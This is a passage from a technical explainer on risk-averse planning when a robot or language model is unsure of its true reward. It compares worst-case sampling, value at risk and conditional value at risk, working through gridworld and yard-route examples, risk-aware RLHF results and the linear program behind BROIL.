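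The cautious robot touched lava less often than the literal one in both simple versions, and the version with raw readings gave essentially the same results. Every method did much worse with classifier features. The paper gives the shares only in bar charts, with a scale that runs to 40% for the simple versions and 80% for the harder ones.

Even a robot that ignored lava completely would finish many runs without touching it. If each cell independently had a 5% chance of being lava, a ten-cell route would touch lava about 40% of the time. The actual maps tended to group the same terrain into patches, which makes accidental contact less common.

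Classifier features caused two problems. The classifier had no label for lava, so it often labelled at least one lava cell as the target, and one such cell is enough to attract a robot. Classification also discards information before the robot starts to reason about Alice's intentions. The robot then has to work out which linear reward function explains the behavior, and how uncertain that reward function is, from features that are no longer a linear function of the readings. Working out the reward function from raw readings is much easier.

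The experiments show that inference and worst-case planning together beat taking the written reward function literally, but they do not show how much each contributes, because they did not include a robot that maximized the average reward over the same posterior. A later study in Hadfield-Menell's thesis suggests that inference helps by itself. Thirty people wrote reward functions for a version of Lavaland with five terrains. When each person wrote one reward function for all the training maps, planning with the posterior mean gave lower regret on 100 new maps than using the written reward function directly.

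For lava itself, however, the choice of rule probably matters. If the prior makes positive and negative weights equally likely, the mean lava weight is zero, so a robot that maximizes the mean would rather cross lava than grass, which has a reward of −0.2. A robot that maximizes the minimum would avoid lava as long as some samples have a bad lava weight. A prior with large possible losses would make the mean-maximizing robot avoid lava too, but the designer has to think of those losses in advance.

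### Avoiding gold as well as lava

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot also avoids good surprises, such as "a giant pot of gold". If the training maps contain no gold, the gold weight has no effect on the likelihood, just like the lava weight. The posterior then contains both positive and negative weights for gold, and the planner uses the lowest. If 20 independent samples of the gold weight are each equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance that all are positive is about one in a million.

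Drawing more samples cannot fix this, because the robot has the same evidence about gold as about lava. How much this caution hurts the robot's performance depends on where it works. In a chemical plant, most unfamiliar substances are probably worth avoiding, but a robot that searches for minerals would be useless if it avoided everything new. The researchers expected that the real solution would be for the robot to ask its designer, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) developed this idea into a method.

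### The number of samples as a hidden risk level

The planner has no explicit setting for caution, but the number of samples acts as one. Take a fixed policy whose return has a continuous distribution over the posterior, and draw $N$ independent reward functions. Now draw one more. Each of the $N+1$ returns is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance that the new one falls below all the others is

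$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

This is also the expected share of the posterior below the sampled minimum. With 19 samples, the robot's return has on average a 5% chance of falling below that minimum. With 99 samples, the chance is 1%. Hadfield-Menell also notes in the thesis that the minimum amounts to a percentile rule whose level depends on the sample size.

The actual share varies from one sample to the next. It exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, because all $N$ draws must fall outside the lowest $\varepsilon$ of the posterior. The last column below gives the expected minimum for normally distributed returns.

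| Samples | Expected share below the minimum | Range in nine samples out of ten | Expected minimum, in standard deviations below the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 0.6% to 28% | 1.49 |
| 19 | 5% | 0.3% to 15% | 1.84 |
| 99 | 1% | 0.05% to 3% | 2.50 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.005% to 0.3% | 3.24 |

Drawing more samples lowers the expected minimum of an uncertain return, whereas in most calculations it gives a better estimate of the same quantity. Suppose a risky route has a mean return of 10 with a standard deviation of 3, and a safe route always returns 3. With 19 samples, the expected minimum of the risky route is about 4.5, so the robot will usually take it. With 99 samples, the expected minimum falls to 2.5, and the robot will usually take the safe route. A faster computer that allowed more samples would therefore make the robot more cautious, even though nobody had chosen to make it so.

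The delivery robot in the yard shows the same effect. It takes the detour if its samples include the tenth candidate, under which the soil is a flower bed, and the shortcut otherwise. With $N$ samples, the chance of the detour is $1-0.9^N$, which is 41% for five samples, 65% for ten and 99.5% for fifty. The robot never takes the middle route, however many samples it draws.

These figures need some adjustment in practice. Neighboring samples from a Markov chain resemble each other, so 1,000 of them may carry only as much information as a much smaller number of independent draws. The planner also uses the same samples to choose its route, which favors routes that happen to look good under them. According to *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification* (2026), if the solution always depends on exactly $s$ of the samples,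 the expected share below the minimum is $s/(N+1)$. With 19 samples and $s=3$, the chance of falling short is 15% instead of 5%.

Taking the minimum at each step has the opposite effect and makes the planner more cautious. Suppose a route crosses two unfamiliar terrains whose scores are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. If the planner uses the 10th percentile for each, the total score has only about a 3.5% chance of being as low as the sum of the two percentiles. The level of caution therefore also depends on how many unfamiliar terrains the route crosses.

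The minimum over sampled reward functions can settle down without being close to the true worst case. *Scenario approach for minmax optimization with emphasis on the nonconvex case* (2019) warns that this can happen if the sampling distribution leaves out the region where the worst case lies. A finite worst case may not even exist. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives an example in which, for every policy, some reward function consistent with the demonstrations makes the worst-case objective diverge. All policies then tie, so the designer has to limit the possible rewards before using the worst case to compare policies.

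A simpler solution is to discard some of the lowest returns. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) uses a related technique, dropping the worst samples when bounding the risk that a policy fails in a new environment. For a fixed policy, the expected share of the posterior below the $j$-th lowest of $N$ returns is $j/(N+1)$. This follows from a standard result that *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable* (2019) also uses. The expected share is therefore 5% for both the lowest of 19 returns and the 50th lowest of 999. With 999 returns, however, the actual share lies between about 4% and 6% in nine out of ten sets of samples, so extra computation now makes the robot's level of caution more precise without raising it.

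## Percentile rules: a return reached with a chosen probability

The 50th lowest of 999 sampled returns is an estimate of the policy's value at risk, a quantity that financial firms use to describe the risk of a portfolio. For a chosen probability $\alpha$, the value at risk is the highest return that the policy reaches or exceeds with at least that probability:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(\pi)=\max\{x : P(\rho(\pi,R)\ge x)\ge\alpha\}$$

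The percentile rule chooses the policy with the highest value at risk. The rule is appealing because its result reads as a guarantee. If the value at risk is 5 at $\alpha=0.95$, the policy has a return of at least 5 with 95% probability, and a hospital that wants to use the robot can compare this with the minimum it requires. The 95% is a probability over candidate reward functions, so it does not mean that the return will fall below 5 on one day in twenty.

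### A loss that does not affect the score

In the yard example, the percentile rule gives these scores:

| Route | Value at risk, α = 0.9 | Value at risk, α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | −40 |
| Middle route | 6 | −10 |
| Detour | 3 | 3 |

At $\alpha=0.9$, the robot takes the shortcut because it returns 10 under nine of the ten candidates, which is exactly the required 90%. The shortcut's return of −40 under the tenth candidate has no effect on the choice, and would have none however low it was. At $\alpha=0.95$, nine candidates are no longer enough, so the shortcut scores −40 and the robot takes the detour. The robot does not choose the middle route at any value of $\alpha$.

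A small change in probability can also make the score jump. If the tenth candidate had a probability of 10.1% instead of 10%, the shortcut's value at risk at $\alpha=0.9$ would fall from 10 to −40. An estimate of that probability from 1,000 independent samples has a standard error of about one percentage point, so the choice of route could depend on sampling noise.

Chen and Bowling (2012), in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization*, place this rule in a family that makes the problem easy to see. Let $q_\pi(\eta)$ be the return at percentile $\eta$ of the posterior, counted from the worst. Each rule in the family maximizes a weighted average

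$$\int_0^1 q_\pi(\eta)\,w(\eta)\,d\eta$$

The mean gives every percentile the same weight, and the minimum puts all the weight on the 0th percentile. Value at risk puts all the weight on percentile $1-\alpha$, so returns at other percentiles do not affect it. The expected minimum of $N$ fresh samples gives percentile $\eta$ the weight $N(1-\eta)^{N-1}$. With 19 samples, about 62% of the weight falls on the worst 5% of the posterior, so planning for the worst sample gives some weight to disasters that a 5th-percentile rule leaves out.

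The percentile rule also ignores good outcomes. Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020), in *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, criticize it for disregarding average performance and say that the resulting policies are typically too conservative. A policy chosen by a percentile rule can therefore leave too much risk of rare disasters while being too cautious otherwise.

### When a solver can find the best policy

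Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, found that how hard it is to find the policy with the highest value at risk depends on the distribution of the uncertain parameters.

The easy case is a reward function whose values follow a joint normal distribution, with means $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Theta$. A policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, with the visit counts $u_\pi$ as weights, so it is also normally distributed. Its value at risk is therefore

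$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(\pi)=u_\pi^\top\mu-z_\alpha\sqrt{u_\pi^\top\Theta\,u_\pi}$$

where $z_\alpha$ is the number of standard deviations for that probability, 1.645 for 95% and 2.326 for 99%. The first term is linear in the visit counts, the second is a multiple of a norm, and the visit counts that a policy can produce satisfy linear equations. For $\alpha$ of at least one half, this is a second-order cone program, a type of problem that standard solvers handle efficiently.

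The risky route from the previous section has a mean return of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, so it scores 5.07 at the 95% level and 3.02 at 99%. The safe route always returns 3, so the robot switches to it when the level rises just above 99%. Mannor (2007), in *Decision Making and Reinforcement under Learning Parameter Uncertainty*, illustrates the method with a machine that wears out over 50 stages. Most repairs cost about 130 with a variance of 1, but one near the end costs 100 on average with a variance of 800. Taken separately at the 99% level, the uncertain repair counts as about 166 and a steady one as about 132, so the repair that is cheaper on average looks worse.

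Ignoring the size of losses below the chosen percentile matters much less in this case, because a normal distribution's mean and standard deviation determine its whole lower tail. At a given $\alpha$ above one half, an unusually large loss can't be hidden below that percentile. The flower bed example differs because it has one large loss and no other outcomes near it.

For general distributions the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance in a reasonable time. Mannor adds that this holds even when the agent knows the transition probabilities and only the rewards are uncertain. The problem is hard because the agent must choose which candidates the policy may fail under. With 100 equally probable candidates and $\alpha=0.95$, a policy may do arbitrarily badly under any five of them. If the agent knew which five to give up, it could maximize the minimum over the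 other 95 with a linear program. But there are more than 75 million ways to choose five candidates out of 100, and the number grows exponentially if the agent samples more candidates and gives up the same share.

Local search can also get stuck, because a mixture of two policies can have a lower value at risk than either policy alone. Suppose the yard has two shortcuts across different strips of soil. The ninth candidate penalizes only the first shortcut, and the tenth penalizes only the second. Each shortcut returns −40 under the candidate that penalizes it and 10 under the other nine, so each has a value at risk of 10 at $\alpha=0.9$. A robot that tosses a coin between them has the same mean return of 5 and a better worst case, −15 instead of −40. But its return is below 10 under two candidates instead of one, so its value at risk drops to −15. The rule therefore penalizes hedging, even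 though people adopt it for caution. This is a failure of "coherence", a set of conditions on risk measures that the next section explains.

Exact methods for a finite list of candidate models use mixed-integer programs, in which yes-or-no variables represent the policy. Steimle et al. (2021) report in *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models* that researchers had applied these programs only to small problems. A second-order cone program is enough when rewards are normally distributed, and *Distributionally robust chance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2022) shows that one is also enough for some problems where the agent knows only some features of the reward distribution, such as its means and covariances.

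### Checking a policy that already exists

Estimating the value at risk of one fixed policy is much easier, because it only requires sorting the policy's returns. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this to check policies that a robot had learned from demonstrations. They used policy loss, the gap between the best return attainable under a reward function and the policy's own return. Higher loss is worse, so the guarantee is an upper bound on loss.

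Their method draws reward functions from the posterior, with the absolute feature weights always summing to 1, since otherwise multiplying a reward function by ten would multiply the loss by ten. It computes the policy's loss under each sample and sorts the losses from smallest to largest. The loss at position $\alpha N$ would be a simple estimate of the value at risk, but it could be too low by chance. They therefore move further up the list, to position

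$$k=\Big\lceil N\alpha+z_{1-\delta}\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)}-\tfrac12\Big\rceil$$

With 1,000 independent samples and $\alpha=0.95$, the bound is the 961st smallest loss instead of the 950th, and it is at least as large as the true value at risk with about 95% confidence ($\delta=0.05$). With 19 samples, $k$ is 20, so there are too few losses to give such a bound. The largest of 19 losses exceeds the 95% value at risk only 62% of the time, and it takes 59 samples for the largest loss to exceed it with 95% confidence.

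Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random grid worlds with eight terrain features. The average bound on the loss was 0.94 after one demonstration and 0.13 after nine. The bound held in 98% of the trials. An earlier bound by Syed and Schapire, which does not use a posterior, was 142.59 after one demonstration and would have reached 0.94 only after 23,146.

They also ranked three driving policies after seeing one demonstration of safe driving. As a comparison, they used a worst-case bound that assumes the least favorable reward function, however improbable:

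| Driving policy | Average collisions | Bound on value at risk | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The worst-case bound ranks the only safe policy last. The demonstrator had changed lanes at random, so the largest difference between the demonstration and the safe policy was the time spent in the right lane. A reward function that depends mainly on lanes would heavily penalize this difference. The demonstration makes such a reward function improbable, and the percentile bound takes this into account.

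The 98% success rate depends on favorable conditions. The true reward functions came from the same distribution as the prior, and the demonstrations were perfect. In another test, the demonstrator took a random action 20% of the time. When the method assumed a nearly perfect demonstrator ($c=50$), the bound often fell below the true loss, while values of $c$ above 1 and up to 10 worked well. The confidence level $1-\delta$ covers only the error from drawing a finite number of samples, not the error in the posterior from overestimating the demonstrator's reliability.

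The method mainly evaluates policies, although Brown and Niekum also used it to improve one in a toy example. At each step they changed the action in one state, choosing the change that most reduced the 99% value at risk, and they stopped when no single change would reduce it further. The resulting policy avoided a terrain that the demonstration had shown to be bad, though not how bad. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the same bound to decide which demonstrations to request.

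### The chance of ending up worse than before

A related rule fixes the return and minimizes the probability of falling short of it. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2024, revised 2026) applies this rule to language models. Developers start with a reference policy that already works reasonably well and train it to produce responses that a reward model scores more highly. The risk to be minimized is the probability that the new policy is no better than the reference policy under the true reward.

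Like value at risk, this rule doesn't account for how far a return falls below the threshold. If the detour is the reference policy in the yard, the shortcut and the middle route both do worse than the detour under only the tenth candidate. Both have a risk of 10%, although the shortcut loses 43 points and the middle route loses 13.

The probability also has a different meaning here. Banerjee and colleagues assume one fixed true reward $r^*$ and a reward model that reports $R=r^*+\text{noise}$, where the noise is normal with covariance $\Sigma$. Their risk is how often training would produce a policy no better than the reference if developers could repeat it with fresh noise, so it isn't a probability over candidate reward functions. The two views lead to the same update in the simplest case. With a flat prior, the posterior for the true reward is centered on $R$ with covariance $\Sigma$,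 and a change $d$ in the policy's probabilities fails to improve it with probability

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{R^\top d}{\sqrt{d^\top\Sigma\,d}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. To minimize this, the agent needs a large estimated gain relative to the uncertainty of that gain.

Ordinary training keeps the new policy close to the reference policy, usually as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which depends only on the two policies. Banerjee and colleagues measure the distance by $d^\top\Sigma d$ instead, so that moving probability toward responses with uncertain scores uses up more of the allowed distance. If the errors are independent, the change in the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is proportional to

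$$\frac{R(x,y)-c_x}{\sigma^2(x,y)}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the score and $c_x$ is an average score for the prompt that gives uncertain scores less weight. Of two responses that are equally far above this average, one with a variance of 4 gets a quarter of the increase of one with a variance of 1.

They prove that no other quadratic measure of distance has a lower risk, provided the noise is normal and the step is small enough that no response's probability can reach zero. For any such measure, the true gain has the same sign as $R^\top v$, where the direction $v$ depends on the true reward and the distance measure but not on the noise. The risk is the probability that $R^\top v$, which is normally distributed, is zero or less. Weighting by the covariance minimizes this risk by making the mean of $R^\top v$ as large as possible relative to its standard deviation. The length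 of the step does not affect the sign of the gain, so taking smaller steps within this range does not make training less likely to fail.

In their illustration, the policy starts by choosing uniformly among three responses, the worst of which has by far the noisiest score. Across 1,000 simulated sets of scores, training that ignored the variances made the policy worse 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for training that used them. The gap was smaller in more varied simulations with 50 to 1,000 responses, where the risk was 5–7% with covariance weighting and 16–19% without it. When the researchers increased the step limit to 200 times the range of the theorem, the risk with covariance weighting was 2.8% instead of the predicted 0.8%, and in one of 20 problems it was higher than without the weighting.

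The theorem is impractical for language models, because any particular long response has a tiny probability and the permitted step is too small to be useful. The researchers therefore use a practical version, Risk-Aware Policy Optimization (RAPO), which uses the variance-weighted scores in ordinary training with the KL divergence but does not guarantee the lowest risk. On 512 prompts with 16 candidate responses each, where they could compute the best update exactly, the optimal risk was about 23%. When the reference policy strongly favored some responses, the risk was 32% with ordinary training and 27% with RAPO.

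The full training runs used an ensemble of 20 reward models to estimate the variances and treated a separate reward model, trained on human preferences, as the true reward. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probability of doing worse than the reference policy rose from 28% to 64% under ordinary training as the limit on distance from that policy was loosened. With RAPO it stayed between 5% and 7%. For the smaller Pythia-1.4B, RAPO made almost no difference under tight limits but reduced the probability from 38% to 25% under the loosest. A more common precaution, subtracting a multiple of the variance from each score, barely helped either model at the setting tested.

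The ensemble's spread can overstate the relevant uncertainty because some of the spread comes from constant offsets between reward models, which a later section discusses. The results also show how often the policy gets worse but not by how much, so we don't know whether the remaining failures are mild.

### When the spread comes from people

Some reward models predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single one. A developer can then train a language model on a low percentile of that range. But the range may reflect disagreement among people, in which case collecting more data will not remove it.

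Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input. In their example, a chatbot for college applicants learns from the preferences of its customers, most of whom are well off and prefer other content to information about a grant for low-income students. Suppose 80% of customers value the other content at 1 and the grant information at 0, while the other 20% value them at 0 and 10. The grant information has the higher average value, 2 against 0.8, but it loses 80% of the comparisons. The researchers prove that standard preference learning ranks options by their average chance of winning a comparison, so it would rank the grant information lower.

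Their method learns a distribution of scores for each response. They trained it on a dataset in which some people had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but did not give the model labels showing which. These two goals often conflict on "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A harmful but helpful answer therefore gets a wide distribution and a poor score at a low percentile. A standard reward model scored the jailbroken response higher in 25.1% of test cases, compared with 20.3% and 13.4% for two risk-averse versions of the new method.

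When the spread in scores comes from disagreement between people, a percentile rule can be unfair to small groups because it ignores how low the lowest scores are. A value at risk at $\alpha=0.95$ means that at least 95% of people would give the response that score or higher. If low-income students make up 4% of the annotators, the value at risk can be high even if all of them give the response a very low score.

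*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) estimates the percentiles directly. For each of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, the model predicts 19 percentiles from the 5th to the 95th. For the 5th percentile, training penalizes a prediction that is one point too high 19 times as much as one that is one point too low, so the best prediction is the score that only 5% of the labels fall below. A second network sets a weight for each attribute based on the prompt, and the model adds up the weighted percentiles.

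Averaging the attributes' percentiles is different from mixing their distributions, although Dorka describes the result as a mixture. Suppose a response is certain to score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness. With equal weights, a mixture would put half the probability on each score, whereas averaging the percentiles gives 0.5 at every level. The averaged distribution therefore loses the conflict between the goals, which helped the earlier method detect jailbreaks, and reflects only disagreement within each attribute.

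For language-model training, Dorka used an exponential penalty on low scores across all the percentiles, which is closer to the soft minimum than to a percentile rule. Compared with training on the mean, this raised the 5th to 25th percentiles of the predicted scores and left the mean about the same. Dorka used the same reward model for training and for the final scoring, so the experiment does not establish that people would see fewer bad responses.

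Separate distributions for each place cause a further problem when an agent takes several steps. In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) point out that such distributions don't record which group holds which values. Suppose two equally large groups score three places. The first group gives A and B one point each and C nothing, while the second gives only C a point. Each place then has the same distribution of scores, half ones and half zeros. A route through A and B gives the first group two points and the second none, while a route through B and C gives each group one. Adding up low percentiles place by place scores both routes at zero. A low percentile taken over whole reward functions, one per group, scores the first route at zero and the second at one. This is why Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues learn a set of complete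 reward functions or policies.

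## Averaging over the worst reward functions: conditional value at risk

A percentile rule scores two policies equally if they have the same return at the chosen percentile, even when one does far worse below it. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) corrects this by averaging the returns below that percentile. To find a policy's CVaR, we sort its returns under the candidate reward functions, keep the worst share $1-\alpha$ of the posterior and take the average. With 1,000 equally probable candidates and $\alpha=0.95$, CVaR is the average of the 50 lowest returns. In finance, it is also called expected shortfall or average value at risk.

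If a policy's returns have a continuous distribution, CVaR is the expected return given that the return is no higher than the value at risk:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[\rho(\pi,R)\;\big|\;\rho(\pi,R)\le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(\pi)\big]$$

The share $1-\alpha$ is called the tail fraction. CVaR equals the mean when the tail fraction is 100% and falls toward the minimum as the tail fraction shrinks toward zero.

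### How the tail fraction changes the route

The three routes across the yard have these scores:

| Route | Tail 100% | Tail 80% | Tail 50% | Tail 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 5 | 3.75 | 0 | −40 |
| Middle route | 4.4 | 4 | 2.8 | −10 |
| Detour | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The worst 80% of the posterior consists of the tenth candidate, with its probability of 10%, and 70 percentage points from the other nine. The shortcut therefore scores

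$$\frac{0.1\times(-40)+0.7\times 10}{0.8}=3.75$$

The robot takes the middle route at every tail fraction between about 53% and 85%, but never under the mean, the minimum or the percentile rule. Averaging over the worst 80% has the same effect here as raising the tenth candidate's probability from 10% to 12.5% and then taking the mean.

Users of CVaR in finance usually choose much smaller tail fractions, such as 10%, 5% or 1%. In the yard, a tail fraction of 10% or less contains only the tenth candidate, so CVaR equals the minimum and the robot takes the detour. In small ensembles, CVaR equals the minimum even at larger tail fractions. With five equally weighted reward models, every tail fraction up to 20% gives the lowest score, so lowering the fraction from 20% to 5% changes nothing.

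CVaR also changes gradually when the probabilities change. Raising the tenth candidate's probability from 10% to 10.1% made the shortcut's value at risk jump, but its CVaR at a tail fraction of 50% moves only from 0 to −0.1.

### A candidate that lies partly in the tail

The conditional expectation above gives wrong answers for a list of candidates. At a tail fraction of 50%, the shortcut's value at risk is 10. None of its returns is higher than 10, so the conditional expectation averages all of them and gives 5 instead of 0. Acerbi and Tasche (2002) warn in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* that most definitions of expected shortfall agree for continuous distributions but can differ when the distribution has jumps, and that some then lose the properties that make the measure attractive.

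The solution is to count only the part of a candidate's probability that fits into the tail. Let $X$ be the policy's return, $q=1-\alpha$ the tail fraction and $x_q$ the return at that percentile. The formula in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* is equivalent to

$$\frac{1}{q}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[X\,\mathbf 1_{X\le x_q}\big]-x_q\big(P(X\le x_q)-q\big)\Big)$$

The first term adds up everything at or below $x_q$, which may include more probability than the tail should hold. The second term removes the excess. For the shortcut at 50%, the formula gives $(5-10\times0.5)/0.5=0$, as in the table.

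### Finding the tail by maximization

A planner needs a form of CVaR that it can maximize without sorting the returns again for every policy. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, provided one for financial losses. For returns, where higher is better, it becomes

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi)=\max_{\sigma}\Big(\sigma-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma-\rho(\pi,R))_+\big]\Big)$$

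where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The number $\sigma$ is a trial cutoff, and the expectation measures how far returns fall short of it on average, with returns above the cutoff counting as zero.

Raising the cutoff by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and the second term by that amount multiplied by $P(\rho<\sigma)/(1-\alpha)$. The expression therefore increases as long as the share of the posterior below the cutoff is smaller than the tail fraction, and decreases once the share is larger. The best cutoff is thus the value at risk, where the expression equals the cutoff minus the average shortfall within the tail, which is the tail's average return.

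With a tail fraction of 50%, the shortcut gives $10-2\times0.1\times50=0$ for a cutoff of 10 and −40 for a cutoff of −40. The maximum is 0, and finding it required no special treatment of the candidate at the boundary. Rockafellar and Uryasev at first assumed continuous distributions. Their later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002), extended CVaR to distributions with jumps, including the finite samples that most applications use.

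Their main result for planning is that we can maximize over the policy and the cutoff together. The policy in the best pair has the highest possible CVaR, and the cutoff is that policy's value at risk if the best cutoff is unique. Since CVaR is never higher than value at risk, the policy's return is at least its CVaR with a probability of at least $\alpha$, so the policy keeps the guarantee that made percentiles attractive.

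When returns are normally distributed, CVaR adds little to value at risk, because both equal the mean minus a fixed number of standard deviations. For CVaR, that number is 2.06 at the 95% level and 2.67 at 99%. The risky route, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, therefore has a CVaR of 3.8 at the 95% level. A robot that maximizes CVaR switches to the safe route, which always returns 3, at about the 97.5% level, while a robot that uses a percentile rule switches just above 99%. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that if a portfolio's losses are normal and the required average return is binding, minimizing CVaR, value at risk or variance leads to the same portfolio. The choice between CVaR and a percentile matters when bad outcomes are rare and large, as with the flower bed.

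### Coherence

In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) proposed four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all four coherent. For a rule that scores policies by their returns, the properties are:

- Monotonicity: if one policy does at least as well as another under every candidate, its score is at least as high.
- Translation: adding the same constant to a policy's return under every candidate adds that constant to its score.
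- Positive homogeneity: doubling every return doubles the score, and likewise for any other positive factor.
- Superadditivity: if we add two policies' returns candidate by candidate, the score of the sum is at least the sum of the two scores. (For losses, the inequality is reversed and the property is called subadditivity.)

Value at risk has the first three properties but not superadditivity, which is why the percentile rule penalized a coin toss between two shortcuts that were bad under different candidates. At $\alpha=0.9$, CVaR gives each shortcut −40 and the coin toss −15, so the robot prefers the coin toss to either shortcut.

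A policy that randomizes between two others has a CVaR at least as high as the weighted average of their CVaRs. The mixture's CVaR is the weighted average of the two policies' average returns over the candidates in the mixture's tail. Each policy's average over those candidates is at least as high as its own CVaR, because its CVaR averages over its own worst candidates.

This makes CVaR a concave function of the visit counts, so any local maximum is also a global one. Finding the best policy for a percentile rule is hard because the agent has to choose which candidate reward functions to fail under. With CVaR, the agent does not ignore any candidate completely, and every further loss in the tail lowers the score.

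Coherence alone is not a reason to prefer CVaR to the mean or the minimum, which are also coherent. The translation property covers only adding the same constant under every candidate reward function. Adding a constant under just one candidate can change which policy the agent chooses, as a later section explains.

### What the number of samples changes

More computation made the robot more cautious when it used the minimum over sampled reward functions. CVaR largely avoids this because its level does not depend on the number of samples, and the estimate settles at a fixed value as samples accumulate.

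The estimate can still be misleading when there are few samples. At $\alpha=0.95$, the worst 5% of 19 samples is less than one sample, so the estimate is the lowest return. For normally distributed returns, the lowest of 19 is on average 1.84 standard deviations below the mean, while the true CVaR is 2.06 below it, so the estimate is too optimistic on average. This holds in general because the formula maximizes the sampled expression over the cutoff. Choosing the policy with the same samples makes the estimate even more optimistic, so a designer should check the chosen policy on reward functions that the planner did not use.

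### A linear program for the mixture

Maximizing CVaR alone can produce absurd caution, because returns above the cutoff do not count. Brown and colleagues mention a self-driving car that decides never to merge onto a busy highway. Their method, Bayesian robust optimization for imitation learning (BROIL), therefore mixes the mean with CVaR:

$$\max_\pi\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\rho(\pi,R)\big]+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi)$$

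The mixing weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. The agent is risk-neutral when $\lambda = 1$ and considers only the tail when $\lambda = 0$. The mixture is coherent because both of its parts are.

In the yard at $\alpha=0.9$, the robot takes the shortcut if $\lambda$ is above 0.980, the middle route if it is between 0.903 and 0.980, and the detour if it is below 0.903. A weight of one half on the mean leads to the same choice as the minimum, because a single candidate with a probability of 10% receives at least half of the total weight.

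When the states and actions are finite and the agent knows the transition probabilities, solving a linear program gives the best policy. A linear program maximizes a linear expression under linear constraints. Standard software solves it efficiently. The method has four steps.

The planner first replaces the policy with its discounted visit counts $u(s,a)$, also called occupancy frequencies. A list of nonnegative numbers is a valid set of visit counts if it balances at every state:

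$$\sum_a u(s,a)=p_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,u(s',a')$$

The left-hand side is the number of visits to state $s$. The right-hand side adds the probability $p_0(s)$ of starting there to the discounted number of arrivals from other states. The equation is linear in $u$.

The planner then writes the return under each candidate as $\rho_i=\sum_{s,a}u(s,a)R_i(s,a)$, which is also linear. Next, it introduces one extra variable $z_i$ per candidate to hold the shortfall below the cutoff, with the constraints

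$$z_i\ge\sigma-\rho_i,\qquad z_i\ge0$$

Finally, it maximizes the following expression over $u$, $\sigma$ and $z$ together:

$$\lambda\sum_i p_i\,\rho_i+(1-\lambda)\Big(\sigma-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i p_i z_i\Big)$$

Positive values of $z_i$ lower the objective, so the solver makes each one as small as the constraints allow, which is exactly the shortfall. (The paper's appendix prints a plus sign before the shortfall term, but the program would then have no finite maximum.) The visit counts then determine the policy. In state $s$, the agent takes action $a$ with probability $u(s,a)$ divided by the total visit count for that state.

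For a grid with 3,600 states, Brown and colleagues solved the program in about two minutes on a laptop, not counting the time to infer the posterior. They compare this with an earlier method that took two hours on a grid of similar size, but that method maximized CVaR for a known reward function in a random environment. In their problem, the expected return under each reward function is linear in the visit counts, whereas in the earlier one, the tail of individual runs depends on how much reward each run has already collected.

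The program fixes one policy for the whole task, and an agent that replans halfway may depart from it. Suppose two candidates are equally probable and the tail fraction is 50%, so that CVaR is the minimum. The first half of a journey loses 10 points under candidate A and nothing under candidate B. For the second half, the robot can lose either 4 points under B only or 1 point under both. The first option gives totals of −10 under A and −4 under B, and the second gives −11 and −1, so the robot should plan on the first. If it ignores the first half and applies the rule again to what remains, it compares worst cases of −4 and −1 and switches to the second option. An agent that maximizes the mean doesn't have this problem, because past losses lower the mean of both options by the same amount.

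### Old machines and unfamiliar cells

Brown and colleagues tested the program on two small problems. In one, an aging factory machine has four states of wear, and in each state the agent can replace parts or do nothing. The cost of replacement follows a normal distribution. The cost of doing nothing follows a gamma distribution, which has a low average but a long tail that grows as the machine ages. They drew 2,000 reward functions from these distributions and set $\alpha=0.99$, so CVaR averaged over the 20 worst.

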